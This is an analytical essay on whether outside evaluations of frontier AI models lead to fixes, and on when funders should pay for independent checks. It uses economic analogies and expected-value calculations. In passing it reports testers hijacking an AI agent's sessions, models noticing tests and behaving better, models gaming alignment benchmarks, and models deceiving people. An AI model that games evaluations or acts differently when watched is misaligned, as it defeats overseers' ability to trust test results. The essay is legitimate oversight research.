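Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, tried to count how often developers act on outsiders' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

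The researchers had set criteria in advance for what counted as a significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of these (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the outside finding.

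Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

No developer seems to have published a reply in the weeks after the study appeared. The obvious reply is that companies fix many problems without announcing it, or announce a fix without saying who found the problem. The study can't detect either. If developers had fixed 56% of these flaws and credited the outsiders for a quarter of those fixes, the result would have been the same 14%. So the true share of findings that led to a fix could be several times the published figure.

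The figure might also be too low for other reasons. A developer may have replaced the model before the report came out, so there was nothing left to fix. Developers had only had a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. When evaluators report a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before release, the evaluators may never publish it as an adverse finding, and checking could work best in these cases. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of outside audits is inconsistent and that system cards often mention outside evaluators with little detail about what they did, so any count based on public documents will have gaps.

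The count could also be too high, since a company can announce a new safeguard that doesn't work. A response that follows a finding may have had another cause, such as the developer's own staff finding the same flaw a month earlier.

Casper and colleagues write that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This doesn't mean that developers ignore most findings, but an insurer has to work from the same limited evidence. If it read last year that a filter missed a third of certain requests and has heard nothing since, it has to price the policy roughly as if the filter still misses them.

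The study also leaves out reactions by customers and courts. If a bank read a report and chose another model without saying so, the public record would not show it.

Some developers' responses to outside testing are well documented. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the holes with a trick that hijacked the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day. Anthropic wrote in the same month that one of the attacks found by American and British government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the hole.

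In both cases the developer had invited the testers, the flaw was specific, and the developer wrote the public account. Such findings plausibly get much better responses than an uninvited academic paper about a model's general tendency to deceive people, a tendency the company might be able to fix only by retraining. But companies have more reason to publicise quick repairs than slow ones, so we can't tell from these cases how common quick repairs are.

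Developers have made more burdensome changes after something went wrong. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after the wave of incidents in 2026. Outsiders investigated one of those incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face, but only after it had caused harm.

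### Restaurants, hospitals and nursing homes

Economists have studied published verdicts in other fields for much longer. The best-known case began in November 1997, when a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but diners didn't see the results. A month after the broadcast, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

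Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspections, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the introduction of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%.

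The county was already inspecting every restaurant, so these effects came from telling the public the results. This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to publish existing reports.

But scores might have risen because inspectors overlooked problems, knowing that a B would cost the owner money. To check, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which inspectors can't influence, and estimated that the cards had cut them by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. So there is fairly good evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the grades, but only weak evidence that fewer people got sick.

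AI has the same difficulty. If a developer's scores improve after somebody starts publishing them, outsiders need a separate measure of harm, like the hospital admissions, to know whether the product is any safer. Incident reports could supply one for common problems, such as leaked records, but no such measure exists for rare disasters.

Customers don't respond to every published grade. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed the research and found that health insurance plans with higher published rankings generally gained customers. But when New York began publishing heart surgery results in 1990, highly ranked hospitals didn't seem to gain many patients. The hospitals whose market share changed were those whose rankings differed from what people already believed. By that logic, a bad verdict could matter a lot for a trusted AI company but will change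 little for one that everyone already considers careless.

Voluntary publication is less reliable. Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants choose for a while whether to display their grade cards, and hygiene improved there nearly as much as where display was compulsory, though Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have expected the rule to become compulsory. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary cards in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants there agreed to post their grades online after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with poor results disclosed less often, but among those with an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that had barely earned it. The researchers' best explanation is that excellent restaurants stay silent partly to show that they don't need the card. If famous AI developers reason the same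 way, outsiders can infer even less from a refusal to publish.

Publishing a score can also lead organizations to put less effort into what it doesn't measure. Susan Feng Lu found that after the US government began publishing quality measures for nursing homes in 2002, homes improved on those measures and got worse on unpublished ones. Hospitals can raise their scores more simply, by treating healthier patients. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues found in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates from heart surgery, surgeons operated more on healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up worse off.

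Judging performance by an average can encourage neglect of rare but serious cases, even if the average covers everything. Dranove and Jin describe a worry that a health plan judged on its customers' average rating will improve preventive care, which most of them use, and spend little on cancer care, which is expensive and which few need. An AI developer judged on average behaviour across ordinary conversations has the same reason to neglect the one conversation in ten million that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

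Developers can also train a model on something very close to the test. Cotra writes that when a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, which measures whether it behaves as its developer intends, it is hard to tell whether training only taught it to game the benchmark. Private questions, like Gray Swan's, make it harder to train a model this way. Changing the questions often would also help, but would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

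Several groups publish grades for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades them from A+ to F. Stelling and colleagues scored developers' safety frameworks, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores don't just reflect unreasonable standards.

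Stelling and colleagues hope that such scores will make companies improve to protect their reputations. So far the results are mixed at best. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Companies might have weakened their commitments further without the scores, but there is no comparison group to test this.

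AI safety grades put less pressure on developers than hygiene grades posted in restaurant windows put on restaurants. A diner sees the grade while choosing where to eat, may be the one who gets sick, and can walk to the restaurant next door. A company that has built its software around one model may need months to switch, and its managers may never have seen the safety grade.

### How a pass can do harm

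A good verdict can make things worse if people trust it too much. This risk is separate from the worry that a bad verdict achieves nothing.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a model handle prescriptions. It would gain $1 million if the model's safeguards are adequate and lose $9 million if they aren't, so it should go ahead only if it is at least 90% sure they are. Like the insurer in the earlier example, it is 70% sure, so it stays out. Then an honest outside team finds the safeguards adequate, which should raise the hospital's confidence only to 88%. The managers see the words "independently verified", treat the matter as settled and go ahead, losing about $200,000 on average. The check was accurate and informative, but without it the hospital would have stayed out and avoided that loss.

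This is more likely when the check covered less than readers suppose. Readers could easily make that mistake about the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which left out OpenAI's safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A pass then partly reflects how little the evaluators could do. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better during the test.

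A company may advertise the access it gave evaluators instead of what they found. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title against confusing the two.

Certification can also hurt sellers who don't have it. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show in a theoretical model that certification can leave a market worse off overall if it is costly, or if it is free but quite inaccurate. When certified goods leave the uncertified pool, the average quality of the remaining goods falls, which can push good uncertified sellers out of the market.

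Suppose 80 of the 100 cars in a used-car market like Akerlof's are good. Buyers pay the average value, $84, and every car sells. Then a garage offers certificates for $5, but only 50 owners of good cars live near enough to get one. Those 50 sell their cars for $100. The other 50 cars include 20 lemons, so buyers will pay only their average value, $68. The 30 remaining owners of good cars won't accept less than $70, so they don't sell. Each of their cars was worth $30 more to a buyer than to its owner, so the market loses $900 of gains from trade, plus the $250 spent on certificates. No new sales offset these losses, because every car was already selling.

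Small AI developers that can't afford a $1 million audit would be like the car owners who live too far from the garage to get a certificate. If customers learn to insist on a certificate, careful small companies may lose business to large ones that are no safer. However, the car example depends on the market having worked well beforehand. If half the cars had been lemons, no good car would have sold without a certificate, and the garage would have made some sales possible.

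Cotra has a more basic objection. She thinks outside groups should aim to verify safety claims and audit compliance, but worries that people are trying to do this too soon. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or falsified, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A formal seal on such a claim would look far more scientific than it was. This is a good reason to publish the evidence along with the verdict, so that others can see how much the verdict rests on judgement. It's a weaker reason to delay all checks, since checkers can already test many narrower claims, such as how often a filter blocks a given kind of request.

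### Scope, expiry and follow-up

Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation should produce a public statement with required sections on what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. If the hospital's managers had read that the team tested only the model's advice on 40 common drugs, they might have been more careful.

Readers might not read a report's scope statement. Dranove and Jin discuss an argument by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore that telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can backfire, because listeners don't discount the advice enough and the adviser may feel free to exaggerate more. A checker who has listed every limitation on page 30 could similarly feel free to write a confident headline. Scope statements will probably help insurers and regulators, who read such documents as part of their work, much more than they help the public. For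 everyone else, the limits need to be in the verdict itself, because "passed for use with 40 common drugs" is harder to misread than "passed".

An expiry date works even for people who read only the headline. Suppose a verdict raises an insurer's confidence from 70% to 88%, but each month there is a 5% chance that the developer changes its system so much that the verdict no longer applies and the insurer's confidence returns to 70%. After a year, there is a 54% chance that the verdict still applies, and the insurer's confidence has fallen to just under 80%. If the insurer needs 80% confidence to write a policy, the verdict should expire after about eleven months. AI companies often replace models faster than that, so a verdict should also lapse when the developer makes a major change.

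Following up on recommendations addresses the problem that Casper and colleagues found. In their proposal for embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, a plan for adopting them, and periodic progress reports. The evaluators' own reports would list the recommendations not yet addressed. Readers could then tell which flaws had been repaired and which had been forgotten, and a developer that repaired flaws quietly would get credit for doing so.

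The evaluators would still need to test the repair, but an improved score can be luck. Dranove and Jin describe this problem in schools. Small classes make average test scores vary from year to year, so the worst performers tend to look better the next year whatever they do. Suppose ten models each let through 10% of attacks, and evaluators try 50 attacks on each. The models will let through five on average, but the unluckiest of the ten will typically let through about eight. If its developer does nothing, the next test will probably show about five, and the developer could claim to have cut failures by more than a third. A follow-up test therefore needs many more attacks than the original, and some should be new, in case the developer blocked only the ones it had seen.

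## When to fund work that companies already do

Careful follow-up tests cost money that a charity or government could spend on something else. AI companies already test their models and try to make them safer, so a funder may reasonably ask why it should pay anyone to work on the same problems when other problems have nobody working on them.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Much safety work also makes a product more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. On *ceselder's Shortform*, one commenter calls alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) probably the biggest obstacle to making AI agents commercially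 useful. Another replies that some safety research, such as work on stopping models from scheming, is unlikely to make AI more profitable.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay written after the Hugging Face break-in, models a company that spends on safety until another dollar would bring it the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If a charity does some of the safety work, the company can spend less on safety.

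For example, suppose a company is willing to spend $100 million on research into training its agents not to do harm. A charity then pays for $10 million of the same research and publishes it. The company now needs to spend only $90 million to reach the same point. Its models are no safer than they would have been, and it has $10 million left over, which it will probably use to build more powerful AI. The essay estimates that the impact of commercially useful safety work is "roughly zero because it would've been done anyway". It recommends funding policy advocacy and research on how to verify treaties.

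In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly advise governments and foundations to favor work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product. They expect companies to neglect such work because competition pushes them to spend on whatever gives them an advantage, while a fall in the risk of disaster is hard to see and others would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. Funding work that mainly makes products more useful may just "replace work that would otherwise have been done" by the companies.

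Delaney and colleagues tried to find out what the companies were already doing. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about human feedback and 19 about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Only one was about building small examples of misbehaving AI to study, and none was specifically about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. Funders who ignore such patterns "might waste resources by duplicating efforts". (The count is more than two years old and omits unpublished work, so it is a poor guide to what companies are doing now.)

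Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have "no significant project pushing them forward, let alone multiple". If so, funding a second team on one problem can leave another with none.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, applies a harsher version of the argument to outside evaluation itself, saying it "should not receive further attention and investment". The author knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, postpone or constrain a model. On this view, evaluators test companies' products for free and draw money and attention away from the campaign for binding laws. Outside evaluation has had some effect, since developers have fixed flaws that government testers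 found, but they did so voluntarily.

### Crowded for research, neglected for verification

A company's spending on a method doesn't give outsiders independent evidence that the method works. Suppose three companies each spend $100 million on training their models to be honest, and all three report success. Another $10 million of the same research will probably add little. But if nobody outside the companies has tested whether the models are honest, even a $1 million independent test would provide the first outside evidence.

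The argument about company budgets applies only when a company can use the charity's work in place of its own. A company can do that with a better training method, but it can't produce an independent assessment of itself, and it has little reason to pay for one that is likely to be unfavorable.

No single source seems to make this reply in full, so it has to be pieced together from several. Delaney and colleagues come closest. They worry about duplication but make an exception for safety evaluations, because companies have an incentive to design tests that they will pass, and outsiders they hire may want to please them. They suggest that governments and philanthropists support evaluation work "regardless of how much AI companies are doing or funding such work". However, their point is mainly about who designs the tests, while the reply also covers checks of particular claims, including claims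 about training methods.

A funder's appeal, *The case for independent AI safety funding*, argues that companies will "prefer solutions that enhance their financial position". Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, among others, to pay for public assessments of audit quality and for research that would make the higher assurance levels possible. But none of these sources compares the value of an independent check with the value of the neglected research the same money could fund.

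Funding figures also don't show how neglected verification is. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 list based partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects about $1 billion for 2026. Its figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rises from $60 million to an expected $350 million over the same period. The list totals roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting, but it doesn't separate verification from research.

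The budgets of individual evaluators are much smaller. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page in a database of nonprofits, gives METR's annual budget as about $8.2 million in 2025. That would be under half a percent of the 2026 total, though METR may well have grown since. Brundage's institute, AVERI, set out to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, which does research as well as testing safeguards, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. So a large funder could easily afford a $4 million check, though it may not be a good use of the money.

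### What a check is worth

The value of a check to society can be written as:

value = p × d × a × L + B − F − C

Here p is the chance that the claim is false, d is the chance that the check detects this, a is the chance that someone then acts, and L is the loss that acting would prevent. B is the expected gain from people believing a true claim they would otherwise have doubted, F is the expected cost of false alarms, and C is the cost of the check.

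Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false, and a check would catch a false claim half the time. Acting on the finding would avert an expected loss of $1 billion, such as a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. If someone acts on such a finding 15% of the time, the first term is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.15 × $1 billion, or $7.5 million. If someone acts 60% of the time, it is $30 million.

The other terms need more assumptions. Suppose the check passes 95% of true claims, and each of those passes has a 5% chance of persuading a cautious hospital or insurer to go ahead with something worth $40 million. That adds about $1.7 million. The check wrongly fails the other 5% of true claims, and each time somebody acts on such a failure, the resulting delay costs $100 million. The check costs $4 million.

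| | Action follows 15% of the time | Action follows 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averted | $7.5 million | $30 million |
| Gain from believing a true claim | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| False alarms | −$0.7 million | −$2.7 million |
| Cost of the check | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| Net value | $4.5 million | $25 million |

The lower rate of action is close to 14%, the share of serious findings that drew a documented public response from the developer, but the true rate could be several times higher.

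The check needs more than a positive net value to be worth funding, because the $4 million could go to a neglected problem instead. The check yields about $2 of benefit per dollar in the first column and about $7 in the second. A funder whose best alternative yields $5 per dollar should pay for the check only if action follows at least 40% of the time. People who agree about how good the evaluators are may therefore still disagree about funding evaluations, because they expect different odds that anyone will act on the results.

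The neglectedness argument mostly affects d, which should be the chance of finding a flaw that nobody else would have found in time. If the developer's staff or another checker would have caught and fixed half of the flaws the verifier finds, the first term falls by half. For an ordinary bug that annoys customers, the term may fall almost to zero. For a flaw that endangers only bystanders, the company has less reason to look for it or fix it.

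The formula leaves out false reassurance. In this example, there is a 5% chance that the claim is false and passes anyway. If people then become less careful, and this raises the chance of a $1 billion loss by two percentage points, the expected cost of the check rises by $1 million. If most readers misunderstand the check, this could easily be its largest cost.

### How much a repeat adds

A repeat of a test is worth most when the first result is hard to believe. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, set out the statistics using a formula from health research. If π is the share of ideas in a field that are true, 1 − β is a test's power (its chance of detecting a true effect) and α is its chance of reporting an effect that isn't there, the probability that a positive result is true is:

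(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

Imagine 100 new techniques for making models honest, of which ten work. Tests with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level will approve, on average, eight of the ten that work and 4.5 of the 90 that don't. So only 64% of the approved techniques (8 of 12.5) work.

Bias greatly reduces the share of approved techniques that work. Maniadis and colleagues define bias as the share of results that should have been negative but come out positive because of how researchers ran, analysed or presented the study. If that share is 25%, only about 25% of the approved techniques work.

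Suppose somebody repeats the test on a technique with that 25% chance of working and gets another positive result. The chance rises to 49% if the repeat has the same bias, and to 84% if an outside team runs it without bias. This is the statistical case for paying an outsider to repeat a company's work, even with the same test. The calculation assumes that chance and bias affect each repeat independently. If the company's staff would explain away the same bad result in the same way every time, their second test raises the chance by even less.

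If ten competing teams each test a useless technique, there is a 40% chance that at least one will report success, and readers may hear only about the successes. The table shows the probability that a finding is true when at least one, two, three or four of ten teams, each with 80% power, get a positive result.

| Chance the idea was true beforehand | Original result only | One replication | Two | Three |
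|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 47% | 91% |
| 10% | 22% | 56% | 91% | 99% |
| 55% | 75% | 93% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Once a result is likely to be true, each further successful replication adds less confidence, because less doubt remains. Before that point, a later replication can add more than an earlier one. For the idea that began with a 10% chance of being true, the first two replications add 34 and 35 percentage points, and the third adds only 8. For the idea that began at 1%, the third adds the most.

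Safety claims often start out more believable than this. The claim in the earlier example was 90% likely to be true, and each check it passes raises that probability, so the next check is less likely to find a problem.

| Check | Chance the claim is false beforehand | Loss averted if action follows 15% of the time | If action follows 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $7.5 million | $30 million |
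| Second, after one pass | 5.5% | $4.1 million | $16.6 million |
| Third, after two passes | 3.0% | $2.2 million | $9.0 million |

If each check costs $4 million, the second roughly breaks even at the lower rate of action and the third loses money. These figures are for independent teams, and correlated errors would make the later checks worth even less.

All such calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows well. When a critic objected that economists rarely know in advance how likely an idea is to be true, Maniadis and colleagues agreed that this is hard to estimate, as is the power of a typical study. They replied that researchers should therefore collect the evidence, and that their own figures were meant for surprising new findings. A funder of AI checks has less to go on than an economist, and would do well to check whether halving or doubling each guess would change its decision.

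A repeat can also be too small to be conclusive. Maniadis and colleagues repeated an experiment on whether an arbitrary number affects how much people want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. In the original, people who first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 50% more than those who first considered 10 cents. In the repeat, with 116 students in Bologna, the gap was about 29% and could have been due to chance. Maniadis and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect was more modest, but warned that it came from one small experiment.

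Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the new results were "entirely consistent with the original" and that it was a mistake to call them a failure to replicate. Maniadis and colleagues themselves noted that the two studies' margins of error probably overlapped. A funder who pays for a small repeat of an AI safety test risks the same kind of argument, because a developer and its critics could each find support in the result.

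### Telling useful duplication from waste

Replication can mean reanalysing the original data, repeating the procedure with new subjects, or testing the same idea with a new design. Maniadis and colleagues take these three levels from Levitt and List. For AI checks, reanalysis is usually the cheapest, so it makes sense to start there. METR found the main weakness in Anthropic's staff survey by reading the questions and answers, without surveying anyone again.

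Sampling can save money too. Suppose a company's claim rests on 1,000 transcripts that an AI model has graded. If 10% of the grades are wrong, someone who rereads 50 transcripts chosen at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only about 39%, and it would take about 300 transcripts to reach 95%. A small sample is therefore good for finding widespread problems but can't reliably rule out rare ones. A funder can pay for the sample first, and pay for a full repeat only if the sample reveals problems or if rare mistakes could be disastrous.

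Finding out what the developer left out of its data requires collecting new data, and a team that does so can also choose a different method. If an outsider has already repeated the original test exactly and got the same result, another exact repeat is hard to justify.

An expensive check is rarely worthwhile for a minor claim. If $20 million is at stake and the claim has a 10% chance of being false, a $4 million check with a 50% chance of detecting a false claim averts only $1 million in losses on average, even if someone always acts on the result. The same $4 million may be well worth spending to check a claim about weapons.

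| Proposal | Should a charity pay? |
|---|---|
| Improve how well chatbots follow instructions, using methods that companies already use | Probably not, because customers already reward companies for this |
| Reread a random sample of the transcripts behind a claim that a filter blocks weapons requests | Yes, because it costs little and the stakes are high |
| Rerun a developer's whole test with the developer's own code, after two outside teams have done so | Probably not, because a fault in the code would affect the third team too |
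| Attack the same filter with new methods and publish the result, good or bad | Yes, if somebody is likely to act on a bad result |

### Scarce people and displaced money

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. METR hires people who might otherwise work at AI companies, and Barnes calls growing its team the central constraint on its research. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them.

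The cost of a check should therefore include the value of the work its staff would otherwise have done. Suppose the researchers on the $4 million check would otherwise have done work worth $10 million more than it cost. The check then really costs $14 million, so it is no longer worth doing if action follows 15% of the time, but it still has a net value of $15 million if action follows 60% of the time.

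Whether to fund this work depends a lot on where the staff come from. If a researcher leaves a company job making agents safe enough to sell, the neglectedness argument implies that the loss is small, since the company will pay somebody else to do the job. The loss is much greater if she leaves a problem that nobody else is studying. A funder could also look for people with different skills, such as statisticians who can reanalyse results. Money helps somewhat with recruiting. Barnes says that rising pay at AI companies makes METR's recruiting depend partly on its fundraising.

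Outside money can also displace money that others would have spent. If a charity gives $10 million for safety checks, and companies and governments respond by spending $6 million less on them, total spending on checks rises by only $4 million, so each additional dollar of checking costs the charity $2.50. This matters less if the charity's checks are better than those they replaced, for example because the developer no longer chooses the checker. Even then, the companies have more money to spend on building AI.

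*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* focuses more on the risk of crowding out political effort. One commenter replies that lawmakers can more easily pass a law requiring checks if organisations can already do them. Another points to existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and says that evaluators' work often helped such laws pass. The essay's complaint that evaluators depend on laws that don't exist is weaker now that Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. But the Illinois requirement doesn't show how much evaluators contributed to the law, or whether campaigners could have achieved more with the same money.

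A funder can reduce crowding out by choosing checks that developers wouldn't buy and the law doesn't require. These include tests that no developer invited, repeat tests after a fix, and checks on other auditors' work. Once the Illinois audits begin, a charity could add a further check by having some of them repeated, whereas paying for a large developer's compliance audit would just save the company money.

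*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a less obvious kind of displacement. Incidents alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. This leads to fewer incidents, and the alarm fades. So a charity that prevents small incidents may only remove the pressure that would have made others act. A published finding can raise the alarm without the damage, and the essay accepts that demonstrating problems seems useful. But it also raises the concern that evaluations done too early might prevent the larger incidents that would move governments. Leaving flaws in place for this reason would mean accepting definite risks in exchange for a political response that may never come. The concern is more reasonable for flaws that evaluators report privately and developers quietly fix.

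### Help to capabilities and dependence on access

Evaluation work can also help companies build more powerful AI. Testers often train a model further or give it better tools to find out what it can do at its best, and Delaney and colleagues note that the lessons may apply to AI systems in general. Their example is METR's tests of whether models can act autonomously, since clear tests give anyone building agents something to aim for.

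Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental insights from safety work matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. This concern is also weaker for repeating an existing test than for inventing a new one. They suggest sharing findings that could be dangerous only with people who work on safeguards, but admit this makes the work harder for others to scrutinise.

They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system becomes safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everybody else. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million, while an accident would cost the developer $200 million and the public $2 billion. If the chance of an accident is 30%, the developer expects to lose $60 million, so it holds the system back. Safety research then cuts the chance to 10%. The developer now expects to lose only $20 million and releases the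 system, leaving the public with an expected loss of $200 million.

If verifiers reported only that the system was much safer than before, they could encourage such a release. If they also published the 10% estimate, a regulator with the power to stop the release would have grounds to do so. Where such a regulator exists, this is another reason to prefer funding verification over the research itself.

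The hardest objection for a funder to answer is that money can't replace access, which developers control. METR's first Frontier Risk Report relied on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* says that unnamed insiders felt unable to criticise AI companies publicly because they would lose access. It also quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said that METR's work up to then had not provided "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements restricted what it could report. Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk assessments, but developers can still decline to take part.

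Funders can refuse to pay for a check unless the evaluators are free to publish a bad result and agree to announce when they start. They can also pay for work that needs nobody's permission, such as testing released models, reanalysing published data or trying a company's published method on an openly available model. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research, for example, doesn't require the largest models. Results from a smaller model may not hold for the larger one the company's claim is about, so research on smaller models is more useful for exposing weak methods than for confirming that a particular product is safe.

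Some of the new charitable money comes with a conflict of interest. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it the third-largest funder on the bulletin's list. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a team that used its money to check OpenAI's claims would depend on a donor that could lose a lot from an unfavorable finding.
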